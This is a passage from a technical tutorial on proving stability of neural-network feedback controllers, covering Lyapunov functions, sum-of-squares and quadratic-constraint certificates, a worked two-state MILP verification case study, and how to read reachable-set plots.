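A trained network rarely meets condition 1 exactly. If the network in the one-dimensional loop were to output −x + 0.01 near 0, the loop would settle at 0.02. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found this kind of error when they tested released controllers from an earlier paper. A controller for a double integrator output 0.3733 at the target, where the correct output is 0. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed guarantee of convergence to it did not hold.

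Karg and Lucia repair the network after training. The activation regions depend only on the hidden layers, so the last layer can change without moving them. On E, the last hidden layer outputs Wx + b for a known matrix W and vector b. The repair chooses new last-layer weights Ŵ and a new bias b̂ with

ŴW = −K and Ŵb + b̂ = 0,

while changing the old values as little as possible. K comes from the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and commands over all future steps when no constraint is active. Under standard assumptions it stabilises the plant, so conditions 1 and 2 both hold after the repair. Inside the terminal set, the network is then also optimal by that measure.

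The problem is convex because both equations are linear in Ŵ and b̂. It has a solution exactly when every row of K is a linear combination of the rows of W. For a system with two states, it is enough to have two neurons that are active in E and have linearly independent weights.

The repair also changes the network outside E. For the one-dimensional plant and the cost x² + u², the optimal gain is K = 1.087. On E only the first neuron is on, so its outgoing weight changes from −1 to −1.087 and the output bias from 1 to 1.087. The second neuron's weight can stay at 1. Above x = 1 the output is then −0.087x − 1 instead of −1, and beyond x = 2.3 it exceeds the actuator's limit of 1.2. The unstable equilibria also move, from −2 and 2 to −2.17 and 2.42. The right order is therefore to repair the last layer, add the layers that clip the output, then verify the loop.

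*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses a lighter version that removes the offset without prescribing the gain. Li and colleagues avoid the problem during training by subtracting the network's output at the target in the formula for the command.

### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* V measures how far the state is from rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. It is continuous, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 elsewhere, and it falls along every run:

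V(F(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in some region D.

If the sublevel set {x : V(x) ≤ γ} is bounded and lies inside D, it is invariant, because V cannot rise above γ, and every run that starts in it converges to 0. V falls at every step, so it approaches some limit v. If v were positive, the run would stay where v ≤ V(x) ≤ γ. On that closed and bounded set the drop V(x) − V(F(x)) has a positive minimum, so V would fall by at least that much each step and eventually drop below v. Hence v = 0, and the state converges to 0. For the one-dimensional loop, V(x) = x² falls whenever 0 < |x| < 2, which proves convergence from every interval [−r, r] with r < 2.

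The sublevel set must lie inside D, or the proof can fail. The system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ converges to 0 from everywhere, but from (10, 5) x₁ first rises to about 109. This trajectory soon leaves the box [−10, 10]², so a function that decreases along trajectories throughout the box does not by itself prove convergence from that start. Such a check proves convergence only from the largest sublevel set inside the box.

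### Ellipsoids from quadratic constraints

The simplest candidates are quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx, with ellipsoids as sublevel sets. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, search for P by replacing each neuron with an inequality. If z is the deviation of a neuron's argument from its equilibrium value and w the deviation of its output, then over a limited range the graph lies between two lines of slopes α and β:

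(w − αz)(βz − w) ≥ 0.

This is a *sector constraint*. For tanh around 0, β is 1, and α is 0.76 on [−1, 1] but only 0.48 on [−2, 2]. The method looks for a positive definite P and weights λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)(βᵢzᵢ − wᵢ) ≤ −ε‖x‖² for all x and w.

The sum is never negative for the real network, so V must decrease. If the plant is linear, x⁺ and every zᵢ are linear in x and w, which makes the search a semidefinite program. A second matrix inequality ensures that the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 lies inside the range where the sector bounds hold. Assuming a larger range allows a larger ellipsoid but makes the sector bounds looser.

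The loss comes mainly from treating the neurons as independent. For the one-dimensional loop on [−r, r] with r > 1, the first neuron's sector is [1/r, 1] and the second's is [0, 1 − 1/r]. The constraints allow the first neuron's lowest slope and the second's highest slope at the same state, although one occurs only at −r and the other only at r. This combination multiplies the state by 2.5 − 2/r, which is below 1 only for r < 4/3, so no proof of this kind can go beyond 4/3, while the true limit is 2. If we describe the same network as a single clipping function with sector [1/r, 1], the factor is 1.5 − 1/r, and the proof covers every r < 2.

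*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) addresses this weakness with constraints tailored to whole layers of ReLUs and to their behaviour over time. These constraints gave less conservative bounds than earlier ones on a small recurrent network. The approach extends to imperfectly known plants. Yin and colleagues cover unmodelled dynamics and time delays, and their examples are a nonlinear pendulum and the steering of a vehicle with an uncertain actuator.

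### Sum-of-squares certificates

Polynomials allow more shapes than ellipsoids. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and finding the squares is again a semidefinite program. Detailleur and colleagues describe a ReLU with argument z and output y exactly, by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

With a polynomial plant, every possible transition of the loop then satisfies a list of polynomial inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 and equations hⱼ = 0. The solver looks for V, sums of squares sᵢ and arbitrary polynomials pⱼ such that

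V(x) − V(x⁺) − ‖x‖² = s₀ + Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼhⱼ.

On real transitions the right side is at least 0, so V falls by at least ‖x‖². V may also depend on the neurons' outputs, so it can have kinks where the network does.

A local proof adds the inequalities of a region Q to the list. Detailleur and colleagues show that this is not sufficient, using the unstable system x⁺ = 2x. On |x| ≤ 0.5, the nonnegative function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 satisfies the decrease condition because it peaks at 0 and the state moves away from this equilibrium. For example, V falls from 3.18 at x = 0.1 to 3.14 at 0.2 and 2.95 at 0.4. The usual remedy is a second optimisation that finds the largest sublevel set of V inside Q. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) does this for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum.

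If Q is known to be invariant, the second step is unnecessary. A run that starts in Q stays there, so adding up the decreases over K steps gives

‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_(K−1)‖² ≤ V(x₀) − V(x_K) ≤ V(x₀).

The sum stays bounded however large K is, so the state converges to 0. V only has to be continuous and nonnegative, and the proof covers all of Q, including the parts outside the largest sublevel set of V that fits in Q. For the loop x⁺ = Mx, the hexagonal safe set fills 98.9% of the square, but an ellipse inside the square covers at most 78.5%. A proof that used only a sublevel set of a quadratic V, which is an ellipse, would therefore miss at least a fifth of the hexagon.

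Detailleur and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that computes V and Q together. It starts with a small ellipsoid from the loop's linearisation at 0 and writes Q as the set where σ(x) ≤ a. It then alternates between increasing a with the shape σ fixed and changing σ so that the new set contains the old one. Every round yields a complete proof, so the algorithm can stop after any round.

Their test plant is x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u with |u| ≤ 1. No controller can stabilise it from every state, because at |x₂| ≥ 2 the growth of 5% per step is at least as large as the strongest correction. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons and imitates a controller that plans ahead at every step. The algorithm stopped after seven rounds at a = 2.84. The proved region has an area of about 3, calculated from the fourth-degree σ they print. It is smaller than the set of states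 from which the imitated controller can find a plan, but contains some states outside that set. They report no run times.

### Learned Lyapunov functions

For plants that are neither linear nor polynomial, V can be a neural network. As with learned barrier functions, a verifier has to check the trained candidate, and any counterexamples it finds are added to the training data.

Li and colleagues train the controller and V together in continuous time, guided by a theorem of Zubov. It characterises the region of attraction exactly, as the set where a certain function W is below 1. One such function is

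W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where x(t) is the run from x and a and p are positive constants. Runs that converge quickly have small integrals. A run that does not converge has an infinite one, which gives W = 1. Training pushes V towards W and draws states both from where V is clearly below 1 and from where it is close to 1, so the samples straddle the estimated boundary. This matters more as the dimension grows. For the cart-pole, the region found in the end fills less than 1% of the training box, and training with purely random samples never produced a controller that passed even a simulation test.

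The table gives the volume of the region, averaged over five training runs, and example verification times for α,β-CROWN and dReal. The volumes depend on each system's units, so they cannot be compared between rows.

| System (states) | Volume of the region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 57.6 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator (2) | 302.5 | 3.0 s | 359 s |
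| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 2,946.5 | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 1,169.2 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, wide input limit (2) | 122.0 | 3.8 s | 114 s |
| Path tracking, narrow input limit (2) | 73.8 | 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 306.1 | 76,443 s | no answer |

Going from two states to four raised the time from seconds to 21 hours. For a six-state quadrotor, 58 hours were enough to prove that one sublevel set is invariant, but not that runs converge. For a twelve-state quadrotor, the evidence is more than a million simulated runs, all of which converged. Longer searches often still found states at which V rises, so neither invariance nor convergence is proved.

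*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) makes the check easier by using a ReLU network for V. V is affine on each activation region, so it is positive there if it is positive at the region's corners other than 0. Its gradient is also constant on each region, so the verifier only has to bound the loop's motion f(x) rather than a product of two complicated functions. V must have a corner at 0, since an affine function cannot have an isolated minimum inside a region. Removing the first layer's biases ensures this, although doing so in a controller is harmful.

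| System (states) | Activation regions of V | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller (2) | 37 | 11 s |
| Two-joint arm with a neural controller (4) | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model without a controller (10) | 107 | 77 s |

None of the three other tools in the comparison certified the arm, whose box has a volume of only 0.38. The arm took 40 times as long as the epidemic model, though it has fewer than half as many states, so dimension alone is a poor guide to the effort. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so the effort grows very fast in the worst case. Their theory assumes smooth dynamics, so it covers tanh controllers but not ReLU ones. They present the result as stability throughout the chosen box, but they do not test whether the box is invariant. Without invariance, stability is certain only in the largest sublevel set of V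 inside the box.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network structures that make V positive by construction, so positivity needs no separate check. It verifies in discrete time that V decreases, using mixed-integer quadratic programs, and then enlarges the certified region without retraining.

### The gap around the equilibrium

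At the equilibrium V does not fall, because the state does not move. A verifier therefore cannot prove a strict decrease on any piece that contains 0, and pieces near 0 must be very small. With V(x) = x² in the one-dimensional loop, interval bounds prove the decrease on [s, t], for positive s and t up to 1, only if t < 2s. About 20 pieces cover [10⁻⁶, 1], but no finite number reaches 0. Most verifiers leave out a small neighbourhood of 0, and what they prove depends on how they leave it out.

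- *A tolerance.* Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, introduce the condition V(F(x)) − V(x) < ε. Taken literally, it lets V rise by almost ε at every step. Their code checks the stronger V(F(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶, which brings every run that stays in the checked region down to about V = 10⁻⁵ but not necessarily to 0.
- *A small box.* Yarbrough and colleagues exclude states with all coordinates below 10⁻⁶ in magnitude, a hole that they put at two to four orders of magnitude smaller than those of competing verifiers. The check gives no information about what the state does inside the hole.
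- *A small sublevel set.* Li and colleagues (in the 2025 paper) check the decrease only on the ring c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂, and also that no run leaves through the edge of the training box. In continuous time both sublevel sets are then invariant, and every run from the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time.

The ring has become a standard test problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark with random rings for a planar quadrotor. In discrete time, checking the ring alone is not enough because the state can jump over it, so the proof must also show that F maps the inner set into itself.

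A hole of 10⁻⁶ around the equilibrium is harmless for a machine that only has to hold a position to within a millimetre, but a proof of convergence to the equilibrium itself has to cover it. Linearisation can do that. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines a dReal certificate for a magnetically suspended iron ball with an eigenvalue check near the target. The largest real part of the eigenvalues was −7.48, and a negative value means stability in continuous time. In general, though, stable eigenvalues only guarantee convergence from some neighbourhood, which could be smaller than the hole.

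*Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* supplies an explicit size for smooth loops. Write F(x) = Ax + h(x), where A is now the linearised loop's matrix and h(x) is of second order in x. Solving AᵀPA − P = −Q for a positive definite Q gives a V(x) = xᵀPx that falls by xᵀQx under the linear part alone. The remainder h can offset this by terms of third and fourth order, so V still falls as long as

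p‖x‖² + q‖x‖ ≤ d,

where d is slightly less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and p and q come from bounds on h. An ellipsoid within that distance of 0 fills the hole if it contains it. With a linear plant and a ReLU network that has 0 inside an activation region, h is zero near 0 and the terminal set fills the hole exactly.

### Choosing a route

| Method | Plant | Network | Proved region | What limits it |
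|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal set | linear | ReLU, with 0 inside an activation region | the chosen initial set | one copy of the network per step |
| Quadratic constraints | linear, possibly uncertain | any activation with sector bounds | ellipsoid | neurons treated as nearly independent |
| Sum of squares | polynomial | ReLU and others with polynomial descriptions | polynomial sublevel set or invariant set | polynomial degree and number of neurons |
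| Learned V | general nonlinear | general, often trained together with V | sublevel set of V | quality of the training, dimension, the gap at 0 |

The terminal-set method is the least conservative in principle. If Ω contains 0 in its interior and the reachable sets are exact, then for every closed and bounded X₀ inside the region of attraction, some finite k works. However, the MILP grows with k, and the required k grows as X₀ approaches the edge of that region.

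The routes can also be combined, because Condition 4 works with any set from which convergence is already proved, whether or not the loop is linear there. If a Lyapunov function certifies convergence from [−1.9, 1.9] in the one-dimensional loop, initial states up to 1.99 need 6 steps to reach that interval, compared with 12 to reach the equilibrium region. The terminal-set argument likewise extends to nonlinear plants if the terminal set is a certified ellipsoid.

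## A complete verification of a two-state system

A case study by Karg and Lucia combines the one-step test for invariance with the terminal-set argument for convergence. Their network imitates a model predictive controller (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Karg and Lucia see such networks as a way to control systems that need an extremely high sampling rate. The paper gives the matrices that define most of its sets, so a reader can redo much of the proof by hand.

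### The plant and the network

The plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu with

A = [0.5403, −0.8415; 0.8415, 0.5403] and B = [−0.4597; 0.8415].

Both states must stay in [−5, 5] and the command in [−1, 1].

The paper calls this plant a double integrator with a time step of 0.1 s, but the printed matrices describe an oscillator. Since cos 1 = 0.5403 and sin 1 = 0.8415, A turns the state by one radian (about 57°) and leaves its distance from 0 unchanged. With u = 0, the state circles the equilibrium, like a mass on a frictionless spring, whereas a double integrator would keep moving at constant velocity. B also fits the oscillator, because the equations ẋ₁ = −x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ + u give exactly the printed A and B if the command stays constant for one unit of time.

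The controller minimises the cost 2‖x‖² + u², summed over all steps. For the printed matrices, the LQR for this cost has gain K = [0.2501, 0.8290], the same as in the paper. So Karg and Lucia did calculate with the printed matrices, and the error is in the description of the plant.

The network has one hidden layer of ten ReLUs. After training, Karg and Lucia adjusted its last layer slightly so that it outputs exactly −Kx near 0. The squared changes sum to 0.00055. The runs look almost the same before and after the adjustment, but only the adjusted network brings the state all the way to 0. Two more ReLUs clip the output to [−1, 1]. Near 0 the loop is x⁺ = Mx, where M = A − BK is the stable matrix from the discussion of wrapping.

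The proof uses seven sets:

| Set | Purpose | How to obtain it | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint set X | states that the requirement allows | given | 100 |
| Initial set X₀ | starts that the proof covers | states from which the MPC can find a three-step plan | 34.6 |
| Linear-law region Λ | states from which u = −Kx never breaks a limit | two pairs of inequalities | 6.34 |
| Equilibrium region E | states where the ten hidden neurons have the same pattern as at 0 | from the hidden layer's weights | 3.78 |
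| Terminal set Ω | states from which convergence is certain | largest invariant set of x⁺ = Mx in E ∩ Λ | 3.42 |
| Outer set Y₁ | contains every state after one step | MILPs with one copy of the network | not published |
| Outer set Y₆ | contains every state after six steps | MILPs with six copies of the network | not published |

### Where the linear law respects the limits

For the linear law to be admissible from a state x, the current command and all later ones must lie in [−1, 1]. This gives infinitely many conditions, |KMʲx| ≤ 1 for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the first two imply the rest.

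Let p = Kx and q = KMx. Apart from the sign, p is the current command and q is the next one. Every matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation, which for M is

M² = 0.498M − 0.187I.

One step of the linear loop therefore takes (p, q) to (q, 0.498q − 0.187p). If p and q both lie in [−1, 1], then the new p does too, because it equals the old q. The new q has a magnitude of at most 0.498 + 0.187 = 0.685. The unit square in these coordinates therefore maps into itself, and all later commands respect the limits automatically. Written out in x, the two conditions are

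|0.2501x₁ + 0.8290x₂| ≤ 1 and |0.6870x₁ − 0.2456x₂| ≤ 1.

Karg and Lucia obtained these four inequalities from a software toolbox. The second pair is necessary. At the state (2, −0.6), for example, the linear law gives a command of almost 0 now but −1.52 at the next step.

Setting p and q to ±1 gives the corners of the parallelogram Λ, which are ±(1.70, 0.69) and ±(−0.92, 1.49). The map from x to (p, q) takes Λ to a square of area 4 and has a determinant of magnitude 0.631, so the area of Λ is 4/0.631 ≈ 6.34. Λ lies well inside the state limits of ±5, so they don't affect it.

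### From the equilibrium region to the terminal set

The equilibrium region E is a quadrilateral with corners (1.13, −1.62), (0.95, 0.84), (0.51, 1.05) and (−1.52, −0.71). It has only four sides because the lines where the other six hidden neurons switch lie further out. Only the corner (1.13, −1.62) lies outside Λ. The linear law would give a command of 1.06 there and −1.18 at the next step.

To find the terminal set, Karg and Lucia computed the largest invariant set of x⁺ = Mx inside E ∩ Λ. They list seven inequalities for Ω, but two of these agree up to rounding, so Ω has six sides:

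| Side of Ω | Origin |
|---|---|
| −0.3264x₁ − 0.9452x₂ ≤ 1.1657 | side of E |
| −0.6533x₁ + 0.7571x₂ ≤ 0.4590 | side of E |
| 0.9971x₁ + 0.0759x₂ ≤ 1.0070 | side of E |
| 0.4307x₁ + 0.9025x₂ ≤ 1.1637 | side of E |
| −0.2889x₁ − 0.9574x₂ ≤ 1.1548 (listed twice) | command limit, Kx ≥ −1 |
| 0.8301x₁ − 0.5576x₂ ≤ 1.1920 | the next state must satisfy the third row |

The last row comes from the shrinking iteration for the largest invariant set. The first round removes the states that the linear law would carry across the right-hand side of E, and the second removes nothing. The sets in the last two rows exclude states near the corner (1.13, −1.62), and the resulting set still fills 91% of E.

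Because M is linear and Ω is convex, evaluating M at the six corners of Ω is enough to confirm that Ω is invariant. The corners are (−1.52, −0.71), (−0.62, −1.02), (0.52, −1.36), (1.05, −0.57), (0.95, 0.84) and (0.51, 1.05). M maps all six into Ω, but it maps the third and fourth exactly onto the right-hand side, so the terminal set has no margin there.

### The initial set

The initial set X₀ contains the states from which three admissible commands can bring the state into Λ without breaking the state limits. Solving the plant's equations backwards from the third step gives

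x₀ = A⁻³x₃ − A⁻¹Bu₀ − A⁻²Bu₁ − A⁻³Bu₂.

Here x₃ can be anywhere in the parallelogram Λ and each command anywhere in [−1, 1]. X₀ is therefore a zonotope with five generators, two from Λ and one from each command, which explains why it has ten sides. The directions of these sides match the ten inequalities in the paper. (One printed coefficient is 0.4754, but the set's symmetry requires 0.4795.)

The corners of X₀ are ±(3.58, 1.07), ±(2.43, 2.60), ±(−0.28, 3.02), ±(−2.20, 2.88) and ±(−3.11, 1.20). No state in X₀ has a coordinate above 3.58 in magnitude, so state limits of 3.6 would have given the same set as limits of 5. The strength of the actuator and the length of the plan restrict X₀ instead.

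### The chain of inclusions

The proof consists of five links:

| Link | How to check it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| X₀ ⊆ X | compare the corners with the limits | every start satisfies the state limits |
| N(x) ∈ [−1, 1] for every x | follows from the two clipping neurons | every command is admissible |
| R₁(X₀) ⊆ Y₁ ⊆ X₀ | ten MILPs, one for each side of X₀ | X₀ is invariant, so the state limits hold forever |
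| Ω ⊆ E ∩ Λ and MΩ ⊆ Ω | the calculation above | runs that enter Ω follow the linear law from then on and converge to 0 |
| R₆(X₀) ⊆ Y₆ ⊆ Ω | seven MILPs, one for each listed inequality of Ω | every run from X₀ is in Ω after six steps |

The sides of Y₁ are parallel to those of X₀, and the sides of Y₆ are parallel to those of Ω. Y₁ and Y₆ may be larger than the true reachable sets, but this can't cause a false alarm. Each of their sides touches the true set, so if Y₆ extends beyond a side of Ω, some real run does too.

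Without the fifth link, a run might never settle, since this plant circles forever if the controller does nothing.

Encoding all 12 ReLUs takes 12 binary variables for one step and 72 for six. Those 72 variables have 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, combinations, but most are impossible. The ten hidden neurons have at most 56 patterns, and for each of these the clipped output is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. A single step therefore has at most 56 × 3 = 168 possible patterns, out of 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Karg and Lucia report no solving times. Larger networks are harder to verify, and *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* describes tighter bounds on the neurons as only a partial remedy.

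Neither computed inclusion could hold for the double integrator that the paper names. Suppose x₁ were a position and x₂ a velocity, with a time step of 0.1 s. From the corner (3.58, 1.07), the position would increase to about 3.69 at the next step, outside X₀, whatever the controller did. The velocity could change by at most 0.1 per step, so a trajectory starting at velocity 3.02 would still have a velocity of at least 2.42 after six steps, above the maximum of 1.05 in Ω. The result is therefore valid for an oscillator but gives no information about a double integrator.

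### The run with the least room

The start (−3.58, −1.07) is one of the two most difficult in X₀. Only one sequence of three commands takes it into Λ, so the imitated controller has no choice until step 3. If it follows the linear law from then on, the run is:

| Step | State | Command | Position relative to the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−3.58, −1.07) | 1 | corner of X₀ |
| 1 | (−1.50, −2.75) | 1 | on the boundary of X₀ |
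| 2 | (1.04, −1.90) | 1 | inside X₀ |
| 3 | (1.70, 0.69) | −1 | corner of Λ |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.97) | −1 | 0.05 outside Ω |
| 5 | (0.08, 0.35) | −0.31 | inside Ω |

At step 1 the state is exactly on the boundary, even though the controller has used its strongest command. A command of 0.99 would have put it about 0.008 outside, and the one-step test would have failed. The network therefore has to output exactly 1 at this corner and exactly −1 at the opposite one. Clipping makes this possible because it turns any output of 1 or more into exactly 1. But training only makes the network approximate the MPC, so its unclipped output here could be 0.99, which is close to the MPC's command but would make the proof fail.

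Karg and Lucia report that the inclusion holds but do not print the ten optimal values, so it is unclear whether the inclusion holds exactly or only within the solver's numerical tolerance. Choosing a slightly different initial set with some margin would have avoided this uncertainty.

### Adding a disturbance

Any disturbance that can push the state in every direction, however small, breaks this proof. From the corner of X₀, even the best command leaves the state on the boundary, where a disturbance can push it outside. The same happens on the right side of Ω.

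A persistent disturbance also makes convergence to 0 impossible. Suppose it can change each state by up to 0.1 per step. Adding up its effects through the powers of M shows that the linear loop can still be as far as 0.27 from 0 in x₁ and 0.26 in x₂ after any number of steps. The region within these limits lies inside Ω, so the linear law still applies there. One can therefore prove only that runs end up in a small region around 0.

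The MILPs are easy to extend. In a later dissertation, Karg adds the disturbance at each step as a continuous variable, so the number of binary variables does not change. Karg also uses the several-step version of the invariance test and corrects the condition on the large constant in the ReLU encoding.

The dissertation's example is a real double integrator, with A = [1, 0.1; 0, 1] and B = [0.005; 0.1], state limits of ±3 and a network with 15 hidden neurons. Karg generated the training data with an MPC that allows for an estimated error in the network's imitation. This leaves a margin for the kind of small error that is not acceptable at the corner of X₀. The dissertation proves asymptotic stability only without a disturbance. With a disturbance, it bounds the average cost per step instead. If the state never leaves an invariant set, the long-run average cost is at most the largest one-step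 cost in that set. In 50 simulated runs, the average cost had fallen below this bound after 190 steps.

*A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (Teichrib and Schulze Darup, 2025) extends the approach to plants that follow different affine laws in different regions. Its MILPs compute sets that are invariant under every disturbance within given bounds, which can then be used to certify stability and constraint satisfaction.

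### Enlarging the initial set

An enlarged copy of X₀ fails the one-step test for every network, because enlarging the set moves its corners outwards while the strongest command stays the same. If X₀ were 10% larger, the best command at the corner would leave the next state about 0.08 outside the enlarged set.

A larger set with a different shape can still work. If the MPC plans four steps ahead instead of three, the states with a feasible plan form a twelve-sided zonotope that contains X₀. The network would have to learn the new controller, and all the MILPs would have to run again, probably with more than six steps.

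With u = 0, the state's distance from the origin never changes, so the disc of radius 5 is controlled invariant for the plant. The disc has area 78.5, and X₀ covers only 44% of it.

### Using fewer steps

Karg and Lucia report that the inclusion in Ω holds for k = 6. No network can achieve it for k = 4 or less. From the initial state (−3.58, −1.07), no sequence of four admissible commands brings the state closer to Ω than the 0.05 given in the table. Fewer steps cannot be enough either, because Ω is invariant under the linear law, which could keep a state that reached Ω earlier inside it until step four.

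With five steps, suitable commands exist for every start in X₀. The paper does not print the network's weights, so readers cannot check from the paper whether this network produces those commands. A successful test with k = 5 would need 60 binary variables instead of 72.

A failed test would show only that some run needs longer to reach Ω. The test will succeed for every k above 6, because runs that reach Ω stay there.

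## Drawing the sets and reading the drawings

Papers usually illustrate a proof like the one for the oscillator with a picture of nested regions, but the proof itself is a calculation with inequalities. Pictures are useful for finding mistakes. Rober and colleagues found the heading fault in their robot's controller because the backward sets extended to the wrong side of the obstacle. But a picture can also appear to show a collision that cannot happen or a containment that does not hold.

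| Drawing | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nested sets in the plane | which set lies inside which | how the state moves |
| Activation regions as tiles | where the network follows a single affine law | whether the states there are safe |
| Reachable sets, step by step | the route the system takes | the time, unless each set has a label |
| One state variable against time | when the variable enters or leaves a range | all the other variables |
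| Sample runs on top of an outer set | some states that the loop reaches, and a limit on the rest | which states in between are reachable |
| Level lines of a value function | the smallest margin on the run from each start | how close a start is to an unsafe one |

### Karg and Lucia's nested sets

The oscillator has only two states, so Karg and Lucia could draw its sets in the plane without leaving out a coordinate. Their overview is easiest to read from the outside in:

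- The initial set X₀ is the large ten-sided polygon. The proof covers every start in it and gives no verdict on the others, so the blank area around X₀ is not an unsafe region.
- The outer set Y₁, for the states after one step, lies inside X₀.
- The linear-law region Λ is a parallelogram and the equilibrium region E is a quadrilateral. Their outlines cross, so neither contains the other.
- The terminal set Ω lies in the overlap of Λ and E. Four of its six sides run along the sides of E, so the two outlines coincide along about two thirds of E's boundary.
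- The outer set Y₆, for the states after six steps, lies inside Ω.

E and Ω look almost the same, but only Ω is invariant. Their outlines alone can't show this. The drawing would also have to include each set's image after one step, as it does for X₀.

The drawing is also too coarse to confirm the containments. X₀ has no margin at its tightest corner, where a command 1% too weak would put the next state about 0.008 units outside. At one centimetre per unit, that is 0.08 mm, less than half the width of a thin printed line, so the drawing would look the same if the containment failed by that much.

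Software can test the containment instead, but its result can also be misread. According to *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, "false" from CORA's containment test could mean either that the set was not fully contained or that CORA was unable to decide. The 2026 version therefore returns a certificate that distinguishes the two.

Readers can redraw most of the sets from the printed inequalities by sorting the boundary lines by direction and intersecting each with the next. For example, the lines 0.4307x₁ + 0.9025x₂ = 1.1637 and 0.9971x₁ + 0.0759x₂ = 1.0070 meet at the corner (0.95, 0.84) of Ω. Removing redundant rows first is important. The list for Ω contains one side twice with slightly different rounding, and a program that keeps both lines draws a spike to their intersection at (1.00, −1.51), beyond the true corner at (0.52, −1.36).

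Another drawing in the paper needs a magnified inset to show that only the adjusted network brings the state all the way to 0. A logarithmic axis for the distance from 0 would show this without an inset. A run that halves its distance at every step appears as a falling straight line, while one that settles at 0.02 levels off.

### Projections and slices

When a system has more than two state variables, a two-dimensional drawing has to leave out some coordinates. A *projection* shows every state in the set, ignoring the omitted coordinates. A *slice* shows only the states whose omitted coordinates have chosen values.

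Reachable sets are best drawn as projections, because a slice would omit most of the states. Activation regions and level lines are best drawn on slices. Projected activation regions would cover one another, and a value function takes many values over the states that project to each point of the plane.

If two sets don't overlap in one projection, they don't overlap in the full state space, because any shared state would appear in both projections. This also holds for outer approximations, since they contain the true sets.

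*Overlap in every coordinate plane does not prove contact.* Take the segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) and the segment from (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). Their projections cross in all three coordinate planes:

- at x₁ = x₂ = 0.2
- at x₂ = x₃ = 0.2
- at x₁ = x₃ = 0.5

But x₂ is 0.2 everywhere on the second segment, so the two segments could only meet at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which is not on the second segment.

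A different projection, x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, separates them, because it equals 0 along the whole first segment and 0.6 along the whole second one. A separating direction exists for any two closed, bounded convex sets that do not meet, although it is rarely a coordinate axis. Non-convex sets may have no such direction. For example, a hollow sphere and the point at its centre overlap in every projection.

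Whether an overlap in a plot shows that a system is unsafe also depends on which variables the unsafe set limits. In the competition's navigation benchmark, the obstacle covers a square of positions at any heading and speed. If the true reachable set overlaps that square in a plot of the positions, the robot can hit the obstacle. The unsafe set for attitude control limits all six variables. Sasaki and colleagues plot only one or two of them, so an overlap in their plots would not prove that the system is unsafe.

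A state is in a box exactly when each of its coordinates is in the right interval, so plots can show containment if together they cover every coordinate that the box limits. The unicycle's goal limits all four state variables. JuliaReach covers them all by plotting position in one figure and heading and speed in another. The plots from CORA and CROWN-Reach show only position, so they leave out heading and speed.

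*Projections onto the coordinate planes cannot confirm containment in other shapes.* The tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) fills only a third of the unit cube and does not contain the corner (1, 1, 1). Yet it projects onto the full unit square in each coordinate plane, just as the cube does. For a polytope in half-space form, a bar chart works better. Each bar shows the largest value of hᵢᵀx over the inner set, next to the limit bᵢ. If no bar exceeds its limit, the polytope contains the set, however many states there are.

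*A slice gives no information about other values of the hidden coordinates.* In the cruise control benchmark, the required gap is 38 m when the ego car drives at 20 m/s and 52 m when it drives at 30 m/s. A slice at 20 m/s would show a gap of 45 m as allowed, although the same gap violates the requirement at 30 m/s. Two exact sets intersect if their slices share a point, but they may still intersect elsewhere if the slices don't touch.

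A system with many states has too many coordinate planes to inspect them all. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* shows only one of the 36,315 planes for the space station model, which has 270 states.

### How programs draw a set

A high-dimensional set can have too many corners to list. Many programs therefore use the *support function*, the furthest that a set X extends in a direction d:

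ρ(d) = max {dᵀx : x ∈ X}.

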